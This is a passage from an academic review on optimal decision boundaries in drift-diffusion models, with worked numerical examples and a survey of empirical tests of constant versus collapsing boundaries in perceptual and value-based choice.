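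Chernoff's version is useful in clinical trials and computer simulations, where observations cost money. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, compare an option of unknown value with one known to be worth zero. Each observation costs 1 and has a standard deviation of 100,000, and the prior carries as much information as five observations. If the number of observations must be fixed in advance, the experimenter should take 207, for an expected total cost of 419. Being able to stop at any time reduces the average number of observations to about 119 and the expected total cost to 195.

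Under the best sequential rule, the experimenter accepts a higher probability of error as the number of observations increases. After few observations, the options may still be far apart, so a mistake could cause a large loss and the experimenter should be surer before stopping.

### Known stakes but unknown strength

In a typical dots experiment, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the motion is strong or weak. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, study a viewer who knows this reward but not the strength of the motion. When the tally of evidence is balanced, a correct answer is still worth as much to this viewer, but the motion is more likely to be weak, so another second of watching will probably teach little.

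If the strength has a normal prior, the boundary again falls to zero, but more slowly. Late in the decision, reaching a tally of b raises the probability of a correct answer from 50% by about 0.4b/(σ√t). With a loss of L from a mistake, the net gain from waiting to reach b is about

0.4Lb/(σ√t) - cb²/σ²,

which is greatest when b is about 0.2Lσ/(c√t). Waiting four times as long therefore halves this boundary, whereas in the uncertain-difference model it would cut the boundary to a quarter. Bather had proved that the boundary declines in proportion to 1/√t in this problem. Fudenberg and colleagues explain that the decline is slower because only one of their two reasons applies: beliefs still move less over time, but the stakes do not shrink.

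No simple formula gives the whole boundary, so Drugowitsch and his co-authors use dynamic programming to compute it backwards in time. They start from a time so late that the viewer will certainly have chosen, when the value of each possible belief is easy to calculate. They then step back five milliseconds at a time, comparing the value of choosing now with the expected value of waiting one more step, minus the penalty for waiting. The boundary lies where the two are equal.

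This method also works when the cost of time changes during the decision. Drugowitsch and colleagues used it to infer that cost from the behaviour of two monkeys and six people, and found that the cost stayed almost constant at first and then rose. A rising cost gives the viewer another reason to lower the boundary.

### Many choices in succession

When a person makes many choices in a limited time, the reward rate acts as a cost of deliberating, as it did in the known-difference model. *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* (Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget, 2016) adds this cost to a model with the same normal priors and signals as the uncertain-difference model. If the person earns an average reward of ρ per second, net of deliberation costs, the cost of each further second is c + ρ instead of c, and the boundary falls faster.

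Suppose c = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2. The cost of a second is then three times as high as in a single choice, and the late boundary is a third as high. With s = a = 1, the boundary after nine seconds is about 0.17 instead of 0.5. Longer waits between choices bring the rule closer to the one for a single choice.

The general level of rewards therefore matters in a series of choices. If the lunches are better on average, ρ is higher, so the person should spend less time on each choice. In a single choice, making both lunches better by the same known amount changes nothing, because it adds equally to the value of choosing now and of choosing later. The boundary depends on what the person expects from the whole series, not on the unusually high value of one particular pair, which they don't know in advance.

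The incentive to hurry disappears if a person has a fixed number of choices and unlimited time, because deciding quickly no longer leaves time for extra rewards. In an experiment by Milosavljevic and colleagues, participants took surprisingly long to choose between two attractive foods. Tajima and colleagues defend the participants by pointing out that they had to make a set number of choices and received one of the foods they had picked, so they lost no rewards by being slow.

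A boundary on a single tally is not always enough. If each extra unit of reward adds less satisfaction than the last, the same difference in reward matters less between two excellent meals than between two poor ones. The best threshold then depends on how good both meals seem, which cannot be worked out from the difference between them. Tajima and his co-authors suggest that diffusion models may still come close to the best rule when rewards are moderate, as in most experiments with snacks.

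### Mixtures of easy and hard problems

The best boundary does not always fall when difficulty is uncertain. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) show this in *Time-varying decision boundaries* with the example of a financial adviser deciding whether an asset is rising or falling. At each step, the adviser sees the price go up or down. The tally is the number of ups minus the number of downs, and the boundary is the lead one direction needs before the adviser makes a recommendation.

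Observing an asset doesn't directly reduce the adviser's reward, but the adviser wants to maximise the reward rate and must wait 150 steps after each recommendation before starting on the next asset. In the mixed cases below, easy and hard assets are equally common, and the adviser doesn't know which kind they are watching.

| How often the price moves in the asset's true direction | Best boundary |
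|---|---|
| 70% for every asset | 5 throughout |
| 50% for every asset | 0, so guess immediately |
| 70% for easy assets, 50% for hard ones | 4 at first, falling to 0 by step 44 |
| 70% for easy assets, 60% for hard ones | 5 throughout the first 50 steps |
| 95% for easy assets, 60% for hard ones | 4 at first, rising to 6 |

The longer the adviser watches without reaching the boundary, the more likely the asset is hard. The best boundary therefore moves towards the one that suits hard assets, which is zero if their price movements carry no information. In the third row, for instance, an adviser who has seen 22 ups and 22 downs can be 98% sure that the price movements are useless.

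In the last row, the best boundary instead rises as the adviser becomes surer that the asset is hard. Easy assets need only a small lead because almost every step is in the true direction, while assets with 60% of steps in the true direction need a larger one. The adviser's confidence at the boundary still falls. Four ups in a row at the start imply a 97% probability that the asset is rising, but a lead of six after a long wait implies only about 92%.

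Malhotra and colleagues found that the evidence required should fall appreciably over time only when one kind of problem is extremely hard or impossible. The uncertain-difference model meets this condition because its normal prior makes very small differences, and therefore extremely hard problems, common.

### Deadlines and changing rewards

A deadline makes the best boundary fall even when the difficulty is known. Part of the value of an observation is that the person can take more if it proves inconclusive, and this option disappears as the deadline approaches. Malhotra and his co-authors describe work by Rapoport and Burkheimer, who fixed the maximum number of observations in advance and found that the best boundary fell as fewer remained. Frazier and Yu let the deadline vary at random. In their model, the boundary falls more steeply when the deadline is earlier on average or less predictable.

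Changes in the cost of observations matter as well. *Of monkeys and men* (2016) notes that the boundary also falls when there is a known maximum and each observation costs more than the one before. If observations become cheaper instead, the best boundary can rise. Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues (2019), in *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria*, find this in a task with a deadline after 30 observations. The observer should demand more certainty as observations get cheaper, and then much less just before the deadline. (Fudenberg and colleagues prove that some pattern of costs over time could justify practically any boundary.)

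Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Normative decision rules in changing environments*, consider a reward that changes half a second into a decision, at a time the observer knows in advance. If the reward starts very low and then increases, the best boundary is infinite until the increase, so the observer should wait however strong the evidence is. If the reward starts very high and then drops, the boundary falls to zero just before the drop, so an observer who is still undecided should guess. For less extreme changes, the boundary can both rise and fall during one decision.

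### How much does a constant boundary lose?

The best changing boundary may earn only slightly more than a well-chosen constant one. Boehm and colleagues measured the difference in a task where an observer watches two flashing circles and decides which one flashes more often. A correct answer earned 1,000 points, a wrong one lost 500, and failing to answer within 30 observations lost 1,000. Each observation also lost points, adding up to 500 for all 30, and the deduction either grew or shrank from one observation to the next. The researchers computed the best changing boundary for 201 combinations of flash rates and compared its earnings with those of the best constant one.

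The best constant boundary earned at least 95% of the maximum in 85% of the cases when observations became more expensive, and in 95% of the cases when they became cheaper. The results were similar when the observer was less sure about the flash rates. Constant boundaries did worst in hard tasks with rising costs. They lost nothing in nearly hopeless tasks, because the best rule was to guess immediately.

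These percentages depend partly on the payments. A fixed bonus for every trial would bring all of them closer to 100% without changing the number of points lost. The comparison also uses the best constant boundary for each task, which a person would have to find through experience.

Chick and colleagues' example allows a similar comparison for the uncertain-difference model. Averaging the formulas for accuracy and mean decision time over the prior gives an expected total cost of about 199 for the best constant boundary on the tally. The expected total cost is 195 for the best changing boundary and 419 for the best fixed number of observations. Nearly all of the reduction from 419 to 195 therefore comes from stopping in response to the evidence rather than from changing the boundary over time.

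The loss is so small partly because the best boundary is fairly flat when most decisions end. In this example, the boundary rises for roughly the first 300 observations and then falls, but the average decision takes only about 119. With a constant boundary, the experimenter also accepts a smaller expected difference as time passes, which is much of what the best rule requires.

Boehm and his co-authors argue that a constant boundary is a robust default because these losses are small. They also cite an experiment by Malhotra's group that mixed trials of different difficulty, in which boundaries with many different slopes, including constant ones, would have earned close to the maximum.

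A constant boundary can yield less reward than the best boundary when rewards change at a predictable time. In Barendregt and colleagues' simulations, it yielded about as much when the reward dropped during the decision, but much less when the reward increased, because many answers came before the increase.

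## What must be assumed to read the boundary as a cost-benefit rule?

In the known-difference example, the best boundary was 1.34 for a drift of 1, noise of 1, a loss of 1 from a mistake and a flow cost of 0.1. A researcher who finds someone using a boundary of 1.34 might infer that the person's flow cost is 0.1 per second. But this inference also depends on assumptions about what the person believes, what they are trying to achieve and how the cost of time changes during a decision.

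### What the decision-maker has to know

The person must have a correct prior about the problems they will face. Suppose they expect a drift of 1 but the true drift is 0.2. They will use a boundary of 1.34 and do worse than if they had guessed immediately. A researcher who believes that the person knows the true drift will mistake them for someone very patient and infer a flow cost of 0.036.

Participants in an experiment may well hold the wrong prior, because the experimenter chooses the problems. The students in Krajbich's snack experiment saw only pairs that differed by at most five rating points, but they may have arrived with expectations from shops, where options often differ more. If so, their boundary may not have suited the experiment. The uncertain-difference model's prediction that pooled accuracy falls with decision time also requires a correct prior. Fudenberg and colleagues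 expect it to hold roughly when beliefs are roughly correct, but they have not proved this.

The person also has to know how noisy the evidence is, since the same tally is less convincing when the noise is greater. If the drift is 1 but σ² is 2 rather than 1, a tally of 1.34 leaves a 21% chance of error instead of 6%. The best boundary is then 1.86. Someone who underestimates the noise and stops at 1.34 will look impatient, as if a second cost them 0.16.

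Finally, the person has to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose someone faces a mixture of easy and hard problems but never takes a long wait as a sign that the problem is hard. They might keep the boundary constant for that reason alone. A researcher who assumes Bayesian updating would have to explain that constant boundary differently, for example by a cost of time that falls during the decision.

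### What the researcher has to know

The same boundary can be best for different objectives. In the reward-rate example, a boundary of 0.65 was best for someone making a series of decisions. It would also be best for someone making a single choice with a loss of 1 and a flow cost of 0.331. An experimenter could tell these two people apart by lengthening the waits between decisions. The first person should then raise the boundary, while the second has no reason to change it.

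People may also dislike waiting because it delays the reward. If someone discounts rewards by 1% per second, a one-second delay reduces the reward's value by about 0.1 when both options are worth about 10, but only 0.01 when both are worth about 1. The boundary then depends on how good the options are as well as on the difference between them. Fudenberg and colleagues expect such a person to stop sooner when both options look good. They consider discounting a poor description of laboratory choices, which take a few seconds and pay out at the end of the session.

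In value-based choice, the researcher also needs a measure of utility. Fudenberg and colleagues use the difference between two ratings as the drift. The unit doesn't affect which rule is best, because if each rating point is worth two units of utility, the values, the noise, the boundary and the flow cost all double, and the same rule is still best. But if the ratings are unevenly spaced, so that the step from 1 to 2 is worth more to someone than the step from 8 to 9, the researcher will assign too weak a drift to some pairs and too strong a drift to others, and part of the error will carry over into the fitted boundary.

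Researchers can avoid relying on ratings in two ways. *Measuring utility with diffusion models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues) estimates utilities, drifts and boundaries together from choices and response times. *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making* (Bhui, 2019) uses a task in which the experimenter controls how much better one answer is.

### Some cost of time justifies any boundary

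The most important assumption is about how the cost of time changes during a decision. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if this cost can vary freely, every finite boundary is optimal for some pattern of costs. The theorem covers both the known-difference and the uncertain-difference model, and assumes that a person can stop only at a finite set of times, which can be arbitrarily close together.

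The proof works backwards from the last time at which the viewer can answer. Suppose the dots have a drift of +1 or -1 and a noise of 1, a mistake costs a dollar, and the viewer can answer only after one, two or three seconds. We want to justify answering after one second if the tally has reached 1 in either direction, after two seconds if it has reached 0.5, and otherwise after three.

A viewer with a tally of 0.5 after two seconds has a 27% chance of being wrong. Watching for a third second would reduce this to 13%, which is worth about 14 cents. If we charge 14 cents for the third second, a viewer at 0.5 is indifferent between stopping and continuing. A viewer with a smaller tally continues, because the third second is worth more than 14 cents to them, and a viewer with a larger tally stops because it is worth less.

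Suppose a viewer has a tally of 1 after one second. Another second is worth about 4 cents for the evidence it brings, plus another cent because the viewer can then decide whether to buy a third. If we charge 5 cents for it, the viewer is indifferent between buying it and choosing now. We could work backward in the same way through any number of earlier times.

| Tally required after 1 second | Tally required after 2 seconds | Price of the second second | Price of the third second |
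|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 cents | 14 cents |
| 1 | 1 | 6 cents | 4 cents |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18 cents | 4 cents |

The same viewer watching the same dots can therefore have a falling, constant or rising boundary, and each is optimal for some set of sampling costs. These costs never have to be negative, because more evidence can't make a choice worse on average.

In an earlier draft, Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the costs needed to justify a particular boundary "may or may not seem plausible" in a given application. Requiring plausible costs is a substantial restriction if the experimenter sets the cost of time. If the cost is mental effort or boredom, a researcher can only guess its shape and has little basis for rejecting an inconvenient one.

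The theorem also affects how to interpret Drugowitsch and his colleagues' finding that the cost of time rises during a decision. They inferred that cost from behaviour by assuming that the monkeys and people stopped optimally, so the rising cost can't also be evidence that they did. If the shape of the cost is flexible enough, this method can find a cost that fits almost any boundary.

### Predictions that can fail

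A cost that explains behaviour in one condition also has to explain it in others. If a mistake now costs the viewer in the first row of the table two dollars, while the prices of the second and third seconds stay at 5 and 14 cents, the best boundaries rise from 1 and 0.5 to about 1.3 and 0.8. A viewer who keeps using 1 and 0.5 is not weighing those prices against the new stakes, although their behaviour in either condition alone would have looked optimal.

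An experimenter can also raise the cost of each second by a known amount. In the uncertain-difference model, people should then answer sooner and be no more accurate than before at any given decision time. The prediction about accuracy is useful because people might answer sooner for reasons that would not lower the boundary, such as a shorter non-decision time.

Another test is to change what people know. For example, the fall in decision time that Gonçalves predicts for very hard problems should disappear if people cannot tell in advance how hard a problem is. In *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs*, Olschewski, Mullett and Stewart (2023) varied information and costs. They found that people responded to costs but deliberated too long when they didn't know how much two lotteries differed in utility.

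Comparing individuals is less informative than changing their conditions. When Fudenberg and colleagues fitted the uncertain-difference model to each student in the snack experiment, students with higher fitted costs tended to answer sooner. But the fitted costs were estimated partly from those same response times, so the relation does not show that the faster students had a higher cost of time.

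### Recovering the drift and the boundary

Before asking whether a boundary is optimal, we need to know whether a drift-diffusion model describes the choices. *Testing the drift-diffusion model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2020) provides a test that allows a boundary of any shape. The test requires many choices between the same two options, and assumes that the drift is the same each time and that the tally of evidence starts at zero.

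Let σ = 1, and let p(t) be the probability of choosing the more popular option among answers given at time t. The formula for conditional accuracy says that the log odds, ln(p(t)/(1 - p(t))), equal 2δb(t). Therefore

b(t) = ln(p(t)/(1 - p(t)))/(2δ).

This gives the shape of the boundary but not its height, because we don't yet know the drift. To find that, we use the fact that the mean tally at the moment of stopping equals the drift times the mean decision time T. At time t, the person stops at +b(t) with probability p(t) and at -b(t) otherwise, so the mean tally among those answers is (2p(t) - 1)b(t). Averaging over all answers and substituting the formula for b(t) gives

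δT = average of (2p(t) - 1) ln(p(t)/(1 - p(t)))/(2δ).

Fudenberg and colleagues call (2p(t) - 1) ln(p(t)/(1 - p(t))) the choice imbalance. It is zero when the person chooses each option half the time and grows as the choices become more one-sided. If its average is I, then

δ = √(I/(2T)).

Suppose the person is right 80% of the time at every decision time and takes 2 seconds on average. The imbalance is 0.6 × 1.386 = 0.832, so the revealed drift is √(0.832/4), or about 0.46, and the revealed boundary is constant at about 1.52. (The estimators in an earlier draft, Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, omit the factor of 2. They would give a drift of 0.64 and a boundary of 2.15, which imply 94% accuracy instead of 80%.)

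These formulas use decision time, so researchers first have to subtract non-decision time from response time. A fixed non-decision time causes little difficulty. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that if it varies from trial to trial, researchers cannot separate its distribution from the boundary without restricting the boundary's shape. The method also fails when the drift is zero, because accuracy is then 50% at every decision time whatever the boundary. It is an open mathematical problem whether the distribution of decision times is enough to identify the boundary in that case.

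### Comparing the predicted times with the data

We calculated the revealed boundary to reproduce the observed accuracy at every decision time, so we can't use accuracy to test the fitted model. We can test it against the distribution of decision times, because the drift and the boundary together completely determine that distribution, and the calculation used only its mean and how accuracy varied with time.

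We can compare the example's predictions with those of a model in which no evidence accumulates and answers arrive at random at a constant rate. Four out of five answers are for the better option, and the average decision time is again 2 seconds. Accuracy is 80% at every decision time in both models, but the distributions of decision times differ.

| Decision time | Share of answers, drift-diffusion | Share of answers, constant rate |
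|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 30% | 39% |
| 1 to 2 seconds | 33% | 24% |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 27% | 23% |
| Over 4 seconds | 10% | 14% |

The test estimates accuracy as a flexible function of time, calculates the drift and the boundary from it, and uses them to simulate many decisions. It then compares the shares of real and simulated answers in different time intervals, and rejects the model if the differences are too large to be due to sampling error.

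Fudenberg and colleagues tried the test at the 5% level on simulated samples of 1,000 answers each. When the answers came from a constant-rate process, the test rejected the drift-diffusion model in 98% of samples if it estimated accuracy as a straight line. It rejected the model in only 28% if the line could bend at two points, because a flexible boundary can fit much of the mismatch between the data and a wrong model. With two bends, the test also rejected a true drift-diffusion model with a constant boundary in about 11% of samples instead of the intended 5%.

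Allowing the boundary to take any shape therefore requires a lot of data. The students in the snack experiment made 100 choices each and saw each pair only once, which is far too little data for this test. Pooling different pairs would break the assumption of a constant drift and make even a constant boundary appear to fall.

The comparison of times concerns one pair of options. When people choose among several goods, the model must also be consistent across pairs. The revealed boundary must be the same function of time for every pair, and the revealed drift for x over y plus the revealed drift for y over z must equal the revealed drift for x over z.

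For instance, suppose the boundary is constant at 1.5, the drift for chocolate over apples is 0.3 and the drift for apples over crackers is 0.2. The person then chooses chocolate over apples 71% of the time and apples over crackers 65% of the time. The drift for chocolate over crackers must be 0.5, which leaves no parameters to adjust, so the person should choose chocolate over crackers 82% of the time and take 1.9 seconds on average.

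Someone who recognises at a glance that two snacks are close in value, and lowers the boundary for that pair, could be behaving sensibly but will violate the condition of a common boundary. Someone else could pass every part of the test with a boundary that is much too high for the cost of their time. Fudenberg and colleagues say that they test the model "without regard to [the boundaries'] optimality".

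### How much may the drift vary between trials?

The test keeps the drift fixed across trials, whereas the standard model lets it vary. *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* (Jones and Dzhafarov, 2014) examines what happens if that variation can take any form.

The difficulty is easiest to see without noise. Suppose the boundaries are at 1 and -1. A drift of 1.25 per second exactly explains a "right" answer after 0.8 seconds, and a drift of -0.5 exactly explains a "left" answer after 2 seconds on the next trial. If we give every trial the drift its answer and response time require, and call the collection of these drifts their distribution, the model fits perfectly, but the distribution only restates the data in other units. We could do the same with boundaries of any height, so we can't infer from the fit how much evidence the person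 required.

*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) replies that nobody has proposed a model with such arbitrary distributions. In the usual version, described in *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making*, the drift is normally distributed across trials, and the starting point and non-decision time are each uniformly distributed. With these assumptions, the model has seven parameters, however many answers there are. Ratcliff reported in 2002 that it fitted real data from a brightness task but could not fit "fake but plausible data".

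Another assumption that makes the models testable is that the distribution of drifts stays fixed when people trade accuracy for speed. According to *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, the result that the models can fit anything depends on letting this distribution change. If it stays fixed in the noiseless example, halving the boundary halves every decision time and leaves every answer the same, so hurrying would not reduce accuracy. People do make more mistakes when they hurry, so the noiseless model with a fixed distribution is false.

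The reply successfully defends the standard model against the charge that it can't be wrong, but it gives less support to the cost-benefit interpretation. The normal distribution is a convention, and a different distribution could change the fitted boundary. Also, if drift varies between trials, a person who knows this should learn about the drift from the time that has passed, so a constant boundary is generally not the best one when the flow cost is constant. The loss from using a constant boundary may be small, but a researcher who fits one with variable drift can't justify it by Wald's argument.

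### Other reasons for a boundary to fall

*Speed, Accuracy and Caution* suggests that risk aversion, rather than uncertainty about the difference between the options, could explain a falling boundary. It notes that quicker decisions are often more accurate even when people know the quality of both options, which learning about that quality can't easily explain.

To see how risk aversion could matter, suppose a right answer pays $10, a wrong one pays $5, and the person pays for time out of the winnings. Their utility is the logarithm of what is left. At the start, being right rather than wrong is worth ln(10/5), or 0.69. After they have spent $4 on deliberating, it is worth ln(6/1), or 1.79. Spending another 10 cents also lowers their utility more than it would have at the start, especially if the answer turns out to be wrong. Wald's argument for a constant boundary therefore fails, because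 the person faces a different problem from the one they started with, even if the tally is back at zero.

Whether the boundary should rise or fall depends on how the value of being right changes relative to the utility lost by paying for more evidence. If utility is exponential, both grow in the same proportion and the boundary stays constant, so risk aversion alone isn't enough to make it move. *Speed, Accuracy and Caution* finds conditions under which the boundary falls for a family of utility functions.

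In *Under Pressure*, Camboni and Durandard (2024) study many other changes during a decision. They compare the value of facing the problem now with the value of facing it later with the same beliefs. The range of beliefs at which continuing is worthwhile shrinks if the value of facing the problem with given beliefs falls steadily over time, and expands if that value rises.

A person should accept weaker evidence as time passes if they learn more slowly, perhaps because their attention fades, or if they become more impatient. They should also do so if they are increasingly likely to lose the opportunity, as when a rival employer might hire a job candidate first. If learning speeds up instead, it is worth waiting for the better evidence.

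All these explanations can account for a falling boundary, but they predict different effects when the task changes. If an experimenter tells participants the exact difference between the options and the strength of the evidence, the uncertain-difference model no longer gives a reason for the boundary to fall, while fading attention would still matter. Risk aversion would have less effect if participants paid for time from an account they regarded as unrelated to their winnings. An experimenter could check for fading attention by stopping participants at random moments and measuring how much they learned from the latest second of evidence.

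### Paying for information instead of time

Economists often leave the process of deliberation out of their models. In models of rational inattention, a person chooses how well informed to be and loses utility by an amount that depends on how much they learn. In the known-difference model, this approach is closely connected to one in which a person tallies evidence until the tally reaches a boundary.

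Let p be the person's final probability that the option they choose is the better one. Starting from even odds, the mean decision time is

(σ²/(2δ²)) × average of (2p - 1) ln(p/(1 - p)).

This holds for any stopping rule with a finite mean time, not just for a constant boundary. Multiplying by the flow cost c gives an information cost that depends only on the person's final beliefs. We can therefore model the same person as facing a cost per second or a cost that depends on how certain they become.

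Rational inattention models usually assume a different cost of information, one proportional to the expected reduction in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty and is greatest when the odds are even and zero when one answer is certain. With δ = σ = 1, the two costs compare as follows.

| Final probability of being right | Mean decision time in seconds | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.19 |
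| 95% | 1.32 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 2.25 | 0.64 |
| 99.9% | 3.45 | 0.69 |

Reaching complete certainty would take forever in the drift-diffusion model, but its total cost is finite if the cost of information is proportional to the expected reduction in entropy. Sequential sampling gives this entropy cost if the flow cost, or cost per second of watching, is proportional to p(1 - p), where p here is the person's current belief. A second of watching would then cost someone who is 99% sure about 1/25 as much as someone with even odds. Morris and Strack have studied this correspondence between flow costs and information costs in problems with two possible states.

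The best boundary is constant under both a constant flow cost and an entropy price, because neither depends on the time that has passed. But the error rate responds differently to the stakes. Suppose it is 6.4% when a mistake costs 1, as in the example with a boundary of 1.34. If a mistake costs 2, the error rate falls to 2.9% with the constant flow cost. With the entropy price it falls to 0.5%, because the log odds at the boundary are proportional to the stakes. An experimenter could tell which cost applies by varying the stakes, but not by observing a single boundary.

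The relation is less simple in the uncertain-difference model. The precision of the person's beliefs rises at a steady rate, so we can work out exactly how long they deliberated from their final belief, and we can again write the cost of time as a function of that belief. But the person can't reach every combination of beliefs at the cost this function gives. For example, they can't be very sure about large differences and vague about small ones after deliberating for the same amount of time.

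Some models let people choose what kind of evidence to gather. In a 2014 model by Woodford, the person chooses how the signal depends on the values of the options, within a limit on information, but must use boundaries that do not change with time. Fudenberg and colleagues instead fix the signal and let the person choose the stopping rule freely. Hébert and Woodford let the person choose both, with signals drawn from a very general class, and relate the solution to a problem in which the person acquires all the information at once.

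Sannikov and Zhong (2024), in *Exploration and Stopping*, describe every combination of final beliefs and stopping times that a person can achieve by choosing how to learn, given a limit on how fast beliefs can vary. They find that the best way to learn depends closely on the person's attitude to time. If people control their evidence this much, a researcher who takes the signal as given may mistake a choice about how to learn for a choice about when to stop.

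## Do people require less evidence as time passes?

For any boundary, some penalty on decision time would justify it, so we cannot determine from theory which boundary people use. Researchers have compared constant and collapsing boundaries in many experiments and still disagree. In ordinary perceptual tasks, a constant boundary usually describes people at least as well as a collapsing one. The clearest signs of a collapse come from tasks with deadlines and tasks in which a long wait suggests that little is left to gain.

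### What a falling boundary does to response times

Suppose two options are equally good, so the drift is zero, and the noise is 1. With a constant boundary of 2, half of all decisions take less than about 3 seconds. The same is true if the boundary starts at 2.6 and falls in a straight line to reach zero at ten seconds, but the rest of the distribution is quite different.

| Decision time | Share of answers, constant boundary | Share of answers, falling boundary |
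|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 9% | 4% |
| 1 to 3 seconds | 40% | 45% |
| 3 to 6 seconds | 30% | 46% |
| 6 to 9 seconds | 12% | 5% |
| Over 9 seconds | 8% | Almost none |

With the constant boundary, about 27% of those still undecided answer in each further second, whether three seconds have passed or eight, so the tail of response times is long. With the falling boundary, 40% of those still undecided answer in the fourth second and 81% in the seventh. Very quick answers are also rarer with the falling boundary because it starts higher.

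A falling boundary also reduces conditional accuracy over time and makes errors slower than correct answers. A constant boundary has the same effects if the drift varies from trial to trial, so slow errors alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The tail of the response-time distribution is more informative. When the drift varies, the trials that remain undecided are increasingly those with a weak drift, so a smaller share of them end in each successive second. When the boundary falls far enough, that share grows. Slow errors therefore suggest variable drift if the tail is long and a falling boundary if it is short. However, the tail contains so few answers that a few lapses in attention can make it misleadingly long.

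### Constant boundaries in perceptual tasks

The best-known comparison is *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues, 2015), which analysed nine data sets from people and monkeys, covering three kinds of task. It compared three models, which Bornstein and Shvartsman (2015) describe in *Distinguishing between descriptive and rational approaches to collapsing decision bounds*. The standard model had a constant boundary, with drift and starting points that varied between trials. The other two had a boundary that fell along an S-shaped curve, and only one of them included the variation between trials.

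Overall, a constant boundary fit better than a collapsing one. When both models included variation in drift, the constant boundary described most of the people better, but the collapsing boundary described most of the monkeys better. When only the constant-boundary model included the variation, each model described half of the monkeys better, and the constant boundary still described more of the people better, though by a smaller majority. The second comparison is informative because it tests the two explanations of slow errors against each other, while in the first the collapse has to explain something that variable drift does not.

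Voskuilen, Ratcliff and Smith (2016), in *Comparing fixed and collapsing boundary versions of the diffusion model*, reached a similar conclusion with human data. They ran four new experiments in which people judged numbers of items, and reanalysed two published experiments with moving dots. The model with a constant boundary performed better in all six.

Both studies relied on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each extra parameter. A penalty is needed because a model whose boundary can either collapse or stay flat always fits at least as well as one whose boundary must stay flat. To justify its penalty, an extra parameter must make the data at least √n times as likely, where n is the number of answers. That is about 14 times for 200 answers and 32 times for 1,000.

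Bornstein and Shvartsman object that the penalty for a parameter is the same whether it makes the model much more flexible or hardly changes it. They suggest a penalty that depends on how much flexibility the parameter adds, and note that any distortion in Hawkins and colleagues' results would have favoured the constant boundary. They also point out that the main analysis fixed the shape of the collapse, although theorists have derived boundaries that bend in opposite directions for different tasks. These objections matter most for a mild collapse, because a steep one should improve the fit even if the assumed curve is somewhat wrong. The results are therefore good evidence that steep collapses were uncommon among the people in these experiments, but much weaker evidence that the boundaries were exactly flat.

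Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time*, did not assume a shape for the boundary. Their method takes the drift and noise as known and works forward in time. At each moment it searches for the boundary that would produce the observed share of answers, then uses that boundary to calculate how many decisions are still unfinished at the next moment.

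They applied it to three people from an experiment by Ratcliff and Rouder. Each person had judged whether arrays of black and white dots were bright or dark, in about 8,000 trials over 11 days. Zhang and colleagues used only the trials in which the array had equal numbers of black and white dots and people had been told to be accurate, so that they could set the drift to zero. All three people's boundaries stayed level for a long time and then dropped sharply towards zero.

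Zhang and colleagues call these boundaries indicative rather than definitive, and their method gives a particular reason to doubt the final drop. Before estimating the boundaries, they smoothed the response times by fitting a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times. If a Weibull curve rises to a peak before it declines, as response-time distributions usually do, the rate at which undecided people answer grows without limit, which cannot happen with a constant boundary. The smoothing would therefore have forced the estimated boundary down eventually, whatever the real one did. It is less likely to explain the long level stretch, because it pushes the estimate downward.

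### Practice, rewards and the difference between species

Monkeys in these experiments practise far more than people do, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that practice may matter. Finding a good boundary takes trial and error, and a boundary that changes with time is harder to find than a constant one.

A comparison between two groups of people supports the idea that training affects whether the boundary collapses. In the motion data of Palmer, Huk and Shadlen, whose participants had trained extensively, a collapsing boundary fitted better than a constant one. When Hawkins and colleagues repeated the experiment without the long training, a constant boundary fitted better. Both groups were human, so species cannot explain the difference, but the data sets came from different laboratories and may differ in other ways.

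Rewards may also explain the difference between species. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* that the monkeys earned rewards that depended on their performance, while most of the human studies only asked people to be fast, accurate or both. Someone who gains nothing by finishing sooner has little reason to give up on a hard trial. Because the monkeys had both more practice and stronger incentives, comparing the species does not show which of the two was responsible.

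It is also unclear whether participants in the human experiments would have benefited from lowering their boundary over time. The repeated motion task mixed six strengths of motion, from none to 40% of the dots moving together. The best boundary depends on the mixture, and researchers cannot calculate it without explicit payments. A constant boundary in such a task is therefore weak evidence that people fail to adapt.

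### Choices in which the values differ

The uncertain-difference model gives a stronger reason for a collapse when a long wait also suggests that a mistake would cost little. Fudenberg and colleagues looked for one in the choices of the 39 students in Krajbich's snack experiment. For each student, they fitted a boundary of the form

b(t) = 1/(g + ht),

which is constant if h is zero and otherwise declines as a hyperbola. The best boundary in the uncertain-difference model approaches this form late in a decision.

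For 36 of the 39 students, h differed from zero at the 3% significance level. If every boundary had been constant, we would expect about one such result by chance. Fudenberg and colleagues also tried an exponential decline, g exp(-ht), which Milosavljevic and colleagues had used for eight people. The hyperbola fitted better for 30 of the 39. Both curves have two parameters, so penalizing complexity would not change that comparison.

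The boundary calculated from the exact optimal rule seemed to fit about as well as the exponential one. However, the likelihoods were nearly flat, so quite different parameter values explained the data almost equally well, and the researchers used different search methods for the two models. They say a serious comparison would need a larger data set.

A more basic problem is that these fits set the drift exactly equal to the difference in ratings. Errors in the ratings make some apparently close choices quick and some apparent mistakes slow, and a falling boundary can help the model fit both patterns. The result for 36 students is therefore strong evidence against the simplest constant-boundary model, but weaker evidence against one in which the drift varies around the difference in ratings.

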